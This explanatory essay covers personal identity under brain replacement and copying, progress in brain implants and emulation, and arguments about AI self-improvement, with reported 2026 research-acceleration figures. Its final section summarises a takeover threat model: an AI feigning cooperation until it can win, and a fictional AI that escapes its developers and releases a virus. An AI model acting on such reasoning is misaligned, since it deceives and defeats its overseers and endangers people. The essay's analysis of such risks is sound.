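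- In the Psychological Spectrum, which he adapts from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a surgeon changes his memories and character a little at a time until he has those of Napoleon. His brain continues to exist throughout.
- In the Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not duplicates of his own. The more of them the scientists put in, the less he resembles himself and the more he resembles the film star Greta Garbo. At the far end they destroy his body completely and build a copy of her.

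Someone could claim that Parfit survives everywhere in the first two spectrums, but he clearly does not survive at the far end of the third, where the result is a copy of Greta Garbo. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in between, or there are cases in which it is neither true nor false that he survives. A sharp line would mean that he lives if the scientists replace a certain number of cells and dies if they replace a few more. No experiment could find the line, because the beliefs of the person who woke up would not prove who they were. Parfit thinks such a line could exist only if each person had something like an indivisible soul, and he sees no evidence for that.

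In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit concludes that a person's continued existence consists in ordinary facts about their body, brain and mental life. Once we know how many cells and memories carry over, we know everything that happened, even if we can't say whether the person survived. He compares learning whether the person survived to learning that a group of trees on a hill is called a copse, which teaches us something about a word but nothing more about the trees.

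This is why Parfit thinks that identity is not what matters in survival. He thinks what matters is that someone in the future will be connected to you in the right way, with your memories, intentions and character. Usually that person is you. When the teletransporter destroys you and makes a copy, it may be unclear whether the copy is you, but the copy has all of these connections, so Parfit considers this about as good as ordinary survival.

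Parfit applies this even to a case that most people find dreadful, in which a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his copy on Mars, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Most people would say that the man on Earth is about to die and that his copy is only a comfort. Parfit thinks his prospects are not nearly as bad as ordinary death.

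The Combined Spectrum is a powerful argument against a sharp line, but a weaker argument that the two ends do not differ in any important way. Dusk has no exact beginning, but day and night still differ, and somebody might care about being the same person in the clear cases while accepting that other cases have no answer. Parfit needs the case of the divided brain to go further. If having one surviving half is as good as living, having two can hardly be as bad as dying, even though the original person cannot be identical to two different people. This makes it reasonable to think that identity is not all that matters. The argument is harder to apply to the man with the damaged heart, who will have no more experiences after this week and may want more of them for himself, not just for someone very like him.

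Williams puts the difficulty in terms of pain. If I know that the person who wakes up tomorrow will be in agony, it seems that I will either feel that agony or not. Being told that the question is empty would not help me decide whether to be afraid. Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe, though he thinks it is true.

### Ten years, an hour or all at once

Suppose a woman called Anna, aged 40, can choose how to replace her brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Surgeons could do it over ten years while she lives normally, replacing about 270 neurons a second. They could do it in an hour while she stays awake, at about 24 million a second. Or they could scan her brain, destroy it in the process and switch on a complete copy. Suppose that the parts are perfect and that the result is conscious in each case. What happens to Anna depends on what survival requires:

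| What survival requires | Over ten years | Over an hour | Copied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological brain | She dies at some point in the ten years | She dies within the hour | She dies |
| One brain that keeps working, whatever its parts are made of | She survives | She survives | She dies |
| A stream of consciousness with no gaps | She survives only if sleep leaves no gap | She survives | She probably dies |
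| Memories, character and intentions that carry over by any reliable means | She survives | She survives | She survives |
| Being the closest successor to the original | She survives | She survives | She survives, as long as her old brain is gone |

Parfit would say that she keeps what matters in all three cases, whether or not we call the result Anna.

Hardly any of these views gives a reason to prefer replacement over ten years to replacement in an hour. On the biological view, speed affects only how long Anna has left. The view that requires an unbroken stream of consciousness favours the hour, because ten years contain more than 3,600 nights. If dreamless sleep broke the stream, Anna would not survive the first week, but nobody else would survive an ordinary week either. Someone who allows gaps for sleep has to explain why the gap during copying is different, and the likely explanation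 is that a sleeping brain is still there.

Chalmers admits that very fast replacement might interrupt consciousness, because the surgeons would be changing large parts of the brain from one moment to the next. But the hour-long operation is far too slow for that. If a moment of experience lasts about a tenth of a second, the operation replaces less than 0.003% of Anna's brain per moment. It would have to take about one second to replace a tenth of her brain per moment. If any speed is dangerous, it is probably one that completes the operation in seconds, and anything slower is equally safe.

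The more important difference between the hour-long replacement and the copy is that in the replacement, each new part works alongside the old ones before they are removed. This difference is separate from speed. If a scanner took ten years to record Anna's brain, then destroyed it and switched on the copy on the last day, the process would be as slow as the slowest operation, but people who think instant copying is death would think the same of this.

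Parfit compares two operations. In one, a surgeon replaces a hundredth of Parfit's brain with a replica of that part, and repeats this until all hundred parts have been replaced. In the other, the surgeon removes all hundred parts before putting in the replicas. Both end with exactly the same brain. Parfit doubts that his survival could depend on whether the new parts had spent some time connected to the old ones. Anyone who thinks that a person survives gradual replacement but not copying has to say that survival does depend on this. They could reply that the skull is empty for a time only in the second operation, which is at least a large physical difference.

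How long the replacement took would matter in itself if a chip had to be in use for a while before it became part of the person, as an immigrant may have to live in a country for some years before becoming a citizen. Over ten years, the early chips would be in use through years of Anna's work, friendships and arguments while most of her brain was still biological, but in the hour-long operation they would have less than an hour of such use. The idea has some appeal, but it is unclear what the waiting would add, because a perfect chip does from its first second just what the old neuron would have done.

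Views that count copying as survival face a problem because they seem to allow any delay before the copy is made. Chalmers considers a future AI that rebuilds Einstein from his writings, recordings, genes and other people's memories of him. If a person can survive as a copy made from a brain scan, it is hard to say why Einstein could not survive as a sufficiently accurate copy made from records a century after his death. Requiring the information to come from the brain itself doesn't clearly exclude this case, because Einstein's letters also came from his brain, though less directly.

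### Choosing without knowing

A practical reason to go slowly, unrelated to identity, is that real parts would have faults. Anna would have little chance to discover them in an hour, but over ten years she might do so while she still had most of her old brain and could stop. Going slowly would protect her against most ordinary mistakes, though not against a loss of consciousness that left her behaviour unchanged.

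If copying is the only method available, she may do better to wait. Suppose she has 40 biological years left, a copy would last 1,000 years, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the copy would be her. Being copied now gives her an expected 500 years of life. Being copied just before she would otherwise die gives her the same 500 years plus her remaining 40. Waiting is therefore better unless there is a large enough risk that her brain will be destroyed before it can be scanned. If that risk were 10%, the expected total from waiting would fall to about 490 years, and being copied now would be slightly better. The longer the copy is expected to last, the more a small risk of missing the scan matters, so very optimistic promises about uploading could lead healthy people to give up decades they would otherwise have lived for a copy that might not be them.

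The calculation assumes that Anna is uncertain about a fact. If Parfit is right, there may be no such fact, and she should instead ask how much she cares about the connections a copy would keep. Chalmers would happily choose gradual uploading over an increasingly slow biological life, but he thinks the technology may not arrive in his lifetime.

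## How close are artificial brain parts and copied brains?

Real surgeons don't have the perfect parts that Anna's surgeons had. A device that replaced a piece of brain would have to read the signals reaching that piece, work out what the lost tissue would have done with them, and pass the result to the neurons that the tissue used to signal. Most of today's devices do only one of these jobs. Researchers who want to copy a whole brain must capture all of it at once, though they don't have to keep a patient alive. Both technologies may also come too late to matter much, because by late 2026 artificial minds that were never human already do a large share of skilled cognitive work.

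### Reading the brain

Neuralink's implant only reads brain signals, using 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a running summary of the company's announcements, 21 people had joined its trials by 28 January 2026. Several participants have matched the roughly 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person conveys with a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Threads pulled back from the brain of Arbaugh, the first patient, but after the company made changes, 18 of the next 20 people had a better signal.

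These are the company's own figures. Regulators have not yet approved the device, but they will soon have better evidence. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's early studies. In November the American regulator let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that normally decides whether a device reaches the market. The trial will test the implant in people with severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and follow them for 24 months.

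Academic groups have decoded more complicated things than hand movements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which the activity of 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five patients revealed the structure of words they were about to say. But such studies record very few neurons. In a 2022 study, surgeons using the densest available probes recorded at most about 100 at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Even if each of Neuralink's electrodes picked up a different neuron, the implant would record only one in 84 million of the brain's neurons.

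The ultrasound method that Merge Labs is exploring might read much more of the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported in January 2026 that ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and make out details about 100 microns across. A cube 100 microns wide holds about 70 neurons at the brain's average density, so the company also wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. This would probably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

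The founders hope eventually to write to the brain as well as read from it, but Altman may not need that. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) quotes him telling journalists, "Maybe I want read-only." A read-only device might be a very good way to use a computer, but it could never take over the work of any part of the brain.

### Writing memories

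The most ambitious attempts to write to the brain target the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories. Signals there pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. A memory prosthesis bypasses a damaged link between them by recording activity in CA3 and stimulating neurons in CA1.

In the early 2010s, Theodore Berger and colleagues tried this in rats after using chemicals to damage the link between CA3 and CA1. Their chip recorded signals from CA3, predicted how CA1 would normally respond, and stimulated CA1 to match. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with the chip succeeded more than 90% of the time on a memory task, compared with less than 50% for damaged rats without it. The chip did all three jobs that Moravec's surgeon would need from a replacement part, but only for one connection and one task.

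Progress in people has been slower. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) describes a test of the prediction step in eight patients with epilepsy, in which the model accurately predicted CA1 activity from CA3 activity.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) describes a trial that also stimulated the hippocampus. Patients looked at an image and later had to pick it out from others. While they looked, the researchers stimulated CA3 and CA1 with a fixed pattern, which a model had derived from the patient's own activity during successful remembering. A later test mixed these images with ones the patients had not seen in the task. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in roughly one in seven of all combinations and worsening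 in about one in thirteen.

The result suggests that a pattern of pulses can affect memory for particular kinds of content, but the patients' own hippocampus still did most of the processing. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022) warns that stimulation may stop helping once disease has damaged too much of the surrounding network. A true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) still calls memory devices largely exploratory, because researchers do not fully understand how human memory works.

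### Growing new brain tissue

Living tissue could replace parts of the brain instead of chips. On 10 July 2025 ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds ambitious medical research, launched a programme called FRONT to repair the neocortex, the brain's largest part. HHS's *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (2025) presents it as a treatment for stroke and injury. According to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, a team led by Sophrosyne Biosciences has five years to develop grafts from adult cells. Jean Hébert, who manages the programme, says that no existing technology can repair damaged neocortex, restore its normal connections and recover its function.

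Hébert's larger aim, according to Futurism, is to counter ageing by replacing parts of the brain with new tissue. Fight Aging!'s *ARPA-H Launches Program to Develop Replacement Brain Tissue*, a post on an advocacy blog, explains why this might work. When a tumour damages the brain slowly, other regions can take over some of the lost functions, so functions might also move into a healthy graft. But a patient who can still speak may have relearned how, so keeping that ability would not show that any particular memory had moved. The new tissue would also arrive without the old tissue's memories.

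A brain renewed this way would still be biological. On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a patent for a device that would combine living tissue with electronics. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the added neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. The patent describes the inventors' plan but doesn't show that it works.

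Nobody has yet replaced a piece of human brain with a part that does the same job, and converting a whole brain would require doing this for every part. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that our ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If implants improved at that rate, going from 1,024 electrodes to one for every neuron would take about 113 years. A new technique could make this much faster, but Merge Labs has not yet shown that it has one.

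### Mapping the wiring

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, a model of how each part behaves, and a computer that can run the model. Mapping has advanced furthest. In 1986 a team in Cambridge published the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons, which they had traced by hand. In 2024 researchers finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Correcting the mapping software's mistakes alone took 33 person-years. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

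Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The consortium had also recorded activity in that region while the mouse was alive, so scientists can compare the wiring with what the neurons did. By January 2025 people had fully checked only about 2% of the neurons. A human sample of similar size, published in 2024, contained about 16,000 cells, of which people had checked 104.

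Checking takes so long because small errors add up. If each image covers a depth of 20 nanometres, an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 images per millimetre. Software that follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of tracing a millimetre without a mistake. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, an AI system that speeds up checking 84-fold on good images. If it did as well on an entire human brain, 3.6 billion hours would remain, a year's work for 1.8 million people.

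Max Schons, a physician who worked on the 2025 report, thought emulation absurd in 2023, but falling costs have changed his mind. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for correcting errors in the map. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Besides PATHFINDER, he points to a gel that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show its connections, and to protein labels that give neurons distinct colours.

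This is a seventyfold fall in cost even from the low end of Wellcome's range, but nobody has tested the full combination on a whole brain. The demonstration of the coloured labels covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger. Researchers in the United States are now working on ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, which will better test whether mapping can scale to a whole one.

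### Modelling how the parts behave

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how they respond or how their connections change. For a fly, a very simple rule for how neurons respond already works surprisingly well. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its wiring map, using what neuroscientists call leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In its basic form, such a neuron's voltage V follows the equation

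τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I.

Incoming current I raises the voltage V by an amount that depends on the resistance R, while a leak pulls V back towards its resting value V₀ over a time τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections, using what was known about how flies respond to sugar. They then stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

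This is strong evidence that wiring determines a lot, at least for simple reflexes. But the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and the model cannot learn. It also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change a fly's mood and alertness. Other researchers have built virtual flies that walk and fly convincingly, but the one Vaxenburg and colleagues described in 2025 runs on a trained artificial neural network instead of a fly's wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

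In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons addresses the common objection that there is still no convincing digital worm, even though the worm's wiring has been available since 1986. The best attempt so far may be BAAIWorm, from 2024, which models 136 neurons in detail. It can wriggle towards a chemical but cannot learn. Schons answers that worms are hard to record because they twist so much. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely.

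His answer explains the delay, but it also supports the critics' main point that a map is not enough without recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Anyone emulating a human brain would then have to infer what each part does from how it looks. A 2021 study of mouse cortex offers some support for this approach, because it found that a connection's size reliably predicts its strength.

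Learning is the biggest gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) points out that most work on emulation leaves out the long-term changes by which brains learn. A copy without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not form new memories. If Hanson's lawyer were such a copy, she would not remember a client from one meeting to the next.

Researchers cannot easily discover the rules of learning, because the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each sample can be examined only once. The rules also depend on fine chemical details. Benzodiazepines impair memory, for example, and antidepressants alter how people process emotions. A copy with slightly wrong rules might be recognisable as the person at first but gradually change, as someone might after years on a drug. The article estimates that experiments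 to find the rules would cost about $100 million if they required a million measurements, and $5–10 billion if they required a hundred million.

### Running the model

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors. It runs at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity takes ten hours. The researchers guessed the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The model is therefore not a copy of a brain, though it shows that a computer can handle that many simple units.

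The computing power a real emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail must be simulated, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates differed by a factor of 10¹⁵. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a moderately detailed model and finds that one emulation at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, mainly because the state of every connection must be kept in fast memory. By the article's figures, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations.

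Lack of data is still a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. One modern chip can run a simple model of a fly's brain, but nobody has made a complete digital copy of a fly.

### From fly to mouse to human

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and a human brain has 1,230 times as many as a mouse brain, or 614,000 times as many as a fly brain. The work of mapping grows even faster than the number of neurons, because larger brains also have larger neurons with longer fibres. Microscopes have to image the whole volume of the brain, which is 30 million times greater in humans than in flies.

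| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 450 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images at 10 nm resolution | 80 terabytes | about 1 million terabytes | about 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Largest detailed wiring map by 2025 | the whole brain | about 0.2% | less than a millionth |

The raw images of one human brain would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage, by one estimate for 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold, so storage need not prevent imaging a whole brain. But no one has found an equally easy way to reduce the work of cutting and imaging the tissue.

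### Forecasts of cost and time

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) called emulation "far outside current capabilities". According to the summary of the 2025 report, emulations of small animal brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. The summary puts the cost of a mouse emulation at more than $1 billion and a human one at more than $10 billion. It places human emulation about a decade or more away and describes it as requiring an international coalition like the one behind the CERN particle laboratory.

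The human figure looks like a minimum. The same summary projects that the cost of mapping will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, at which a human wiring map alone would cost $86 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates about $4 billion for the imaging equipment, but this assumes much faster microscopes, which would combine techniques that researchers have so far shown only separately.

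Schons thinks the first human brain could run on a computer within the next few decades. Much of the uncertainty comes from money and people, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. With a field this small, it could happen much sooner than forecast if governments suddenly took an interest. It could also happen later, because nobody has finished emulating a fly's brain yet, and each larger brain may reveal something the models left out.

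### Competing with artificial minds

Companies built today's artificial minds without scanning anyone's brain, and can run them on far less hardware than emulating a human brain would need. These systems already solve research problems in physics, while the best emulation of a fly can simulate tasting sugar and cleaning its antennae.

Emulations would also be expensive at first. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If that price halved every two years, it would take about 23 years to fall to $120,000 a year, roughly what a human professional might earn. Cheaper chips would also make purpose-built AI cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That would remove the demand for copied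 workers that Hanson's em economy depends on.

Artificial minds could make emulation unnecessary for the economy, but people would still have personal reasons to want these technologies. An AI that can write software does not let someone with paralysis move a cursor. A person who hopes to outlive their body wants a copy of their own mind, even if a better mind is available.

### Whether AI could speed up emulation

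AI tools such as PATHFINDER already help with the slowest part of mapping, and more capable systems could probably check maps of whole brains with hardly any human labour. They could also design experiments and find simpler models of neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that if AI matched humans at all of this tomorrow, a human emulation might follow in about a year.

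Physical work would take up most of that year. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however clever the planner is. Neurons grown for experiments need months to mature, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The author thinks six months is barely possible if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion, but expects the work to take more than a year.

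The author did many of these calculations with the help of an AI model and presents them as rough. Checking the copy may be the hardest step to speed up. Months are enough to test whether it can talk, but learning whether it still thinks and feels like the original after five years would require watching it for five years of its own time. A faster computer could shorten the wait, but the scan would have destroyed the original, so nobody could see how that person would have changed.

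Replacing a living brain part by part would be even harder to speed up. AI could improve signal decoding and chip design, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients' bodies respond. Neuralink's new trial follows people for two years, and learning the effects of a ten-year replacement like Anna's would take at least ten years.

Brain emulation research could also speed up AI development. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities before anyone had a complete copy of a human brain. This could matter if the brain learns in important ways that researchers don't yet understand. But AI has advanced very far without that knowledge, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million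 on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

Limits on AI like those Altman and Brockman propose might let artificial brain parts or copied brains come first, but at present rates of progress the limits would have to last for decades. They might also slow the development of the AI tools that are making brain maps cheaper.

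## Would the transition be gradual or abrupt?

Most forecasts of human brain emulation assume that people will keep doing the research. If machines took over the work of improving machines, decades of expected progress might fit into a few years. People who expect an abrupt transition think this will happen, while those who expect a gradual one point to the work that faster thinking would not speed up.

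### Machines that improve machines

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Telling the Future quotes the condition he attached, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

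Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three steps:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He adds that disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention could interrupt any of these steps. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, though he thought years would also be a reasonable guess. In 2010 he thought it would be surprising if human-level AI arrived within thirty years.

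The second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Emulations might help find an extendible method if they ran on fast hardware or worked in large groups. Machine learning, which companies now use to build AI, is much easier to extend.

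The third step relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately more intelligent design. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the latest would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

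Whether the transition would be gradual or abrupt depends on r, each generation's percentage gain in intelligence divided by the previous generation's. If r is 1, intelligence grows by the same percentage each generation. If r stays above 1, growth accelerates, and if it stays below 1, growth dies away. Good gives no value for r, so his argument leaves an explosion possible but doesn't show that it would happen.

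Faster computers might produce a separate explosion in speed. Yudkowsky described this in 1996, following an earlier argument by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AIs as capable as humans take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

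Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would grow explosively only if they improved along with programming. He finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. It is also uncertain whether the ability to run a country or win a war would improve in this way, so a sudden jump in research ability need not bring an equally sudden change in who holds control.

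### What faster thinking would not speed up

Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that only thought is needed to double computing speed. If each doubling also took six months of manufacturing, which clever designers could not shorten, ten doublings would take nine years instead of just under four. No doubling would take less than six months. Growth would still be much faster than at any time in the history of computing, but people could measure the trend and plan for it.

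Experiments impose a similar limit. A research project might take six weeks of reading, planning and programming, then four weeks of waiting for a computer to train a model. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so research would go two and a half times as fast. To go faster, researchers would need more chips or a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

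Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos model made them four times as productive on average. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research thought the true figure was about 1.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds that overall progress would rise by less than that because research also needs computing power. In a common economic model, progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stayed fixed, making labour 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress by only about 26%.

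A good reply is that AI could supply far more top researchers. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research thinks the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". A company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers of that quality. In the same square-root model, 100 times as much research labour would make progress ten times as fast with no new chips. But the model assumes that clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing. If some experiments have to be large, extra researchers would mostly wait for computing time.

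Disagreement about this helps to explain why forecasts differ so much. Transformer reports that research based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up at between two and twenty times, while Davidson thinks capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a position paper by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, discusses the obstacles. Mentat's summary of the paper lists shortages of good training data, energy and hardware, as well as the laws of physics. Energy and hardware look like the most serious obstacles, since power stations and chip factories take years to build and physical limits are probably far off.

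Outside the laboratory, institutions and customers would slow the transition further. A hospital will not replace its doctors as soon as a better AI diagnostician appears, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption in general to take decades. These delays are a strong reason to expect gradual change when AI needs people's permission. They offer little protection from an AI that acts without permission, because breaking into a bank's computers does not require the bank to be a customer.

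### AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the routine work of building AI. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). But Anthropic describes deciding what to build as work for its most senior staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI still considers humans central to its research.

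Google DeepMind's figures are the least dramatic. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research as a main finding. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article about the report, gives some of the numbers. Agents produced 11.9% of code changes without human edits in September, up from 7.5% in April. Google's index of its models' capabilities, which combines 92 tests, had been rising by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant. But a few months of data may be too little to tell a real speed-up of that size from chance, so the finding does not rule one out.

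Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, sounded more impressed by self-improvement at the end of November. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports him telling the Financial Times that it was driving the recent leap in his company's models. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he credited investments made six or seven months earlier too, and said there had been no great sudden change. He was discussing newer models than the October report covered, so both accounts could be right. But the report's measurements are better evidence, because he gave none and was promoting products that have to justify about $205 billion of spending this year. Still, a company judging its own risks also has a reason to find them low.

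The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's finding, reported on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The company's index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

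Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several warnings from METR. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have been slower, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

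The company's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the estimate were accurate, it would suggest a serious bottleneck, because a twelvefold gain for each person would have produced only a doubling for the company. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and an obstacle can slow progress without preventing it.

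A doubling could be a single step or the start of an explosion. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, the next three years would bring six years of progress at the old speed. If the pace doubled again each year, to four times the old rate and then eight, the same three years would bring fourteen. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because we can't tell from one doubling whether r is above or below 1. But the evidence makes it hard to maintain that AI has no effect on the speed of AI research.

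### What a six-week delay can do

Anthropic also provided evidence that people can still slow the process down. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then.

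The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Suppose all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, which is more than Amodei promised. At double speed, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as almost 1.8 years at the old speed.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had earlier dismissed Anthropic's call for a way to slow AI development worldwide, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The delay is some evidence against that view. It apparently did not frighten investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But one company's voluntary delay does not show that all the leading companies could slow down together, or that any of them would do so for long.

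### How a takeover could be sudden

Control could change hands abruptly even if AI improved at a steady pace. A prisoner who files through a window bar a little each night stays in the cell until the bar gives way. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

They argue that developers train AI systems but don't choose their aims directly, so a system can end up with aims that nobody wanted, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. Almost any aim would be easier to achieve with more resources, and without humans who might switch the system off or build a rival. An AI that understood this would have a reason to cooperate while it might lose a fight, and to act against humans once it expected to win. In the book's fictional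 example, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus.

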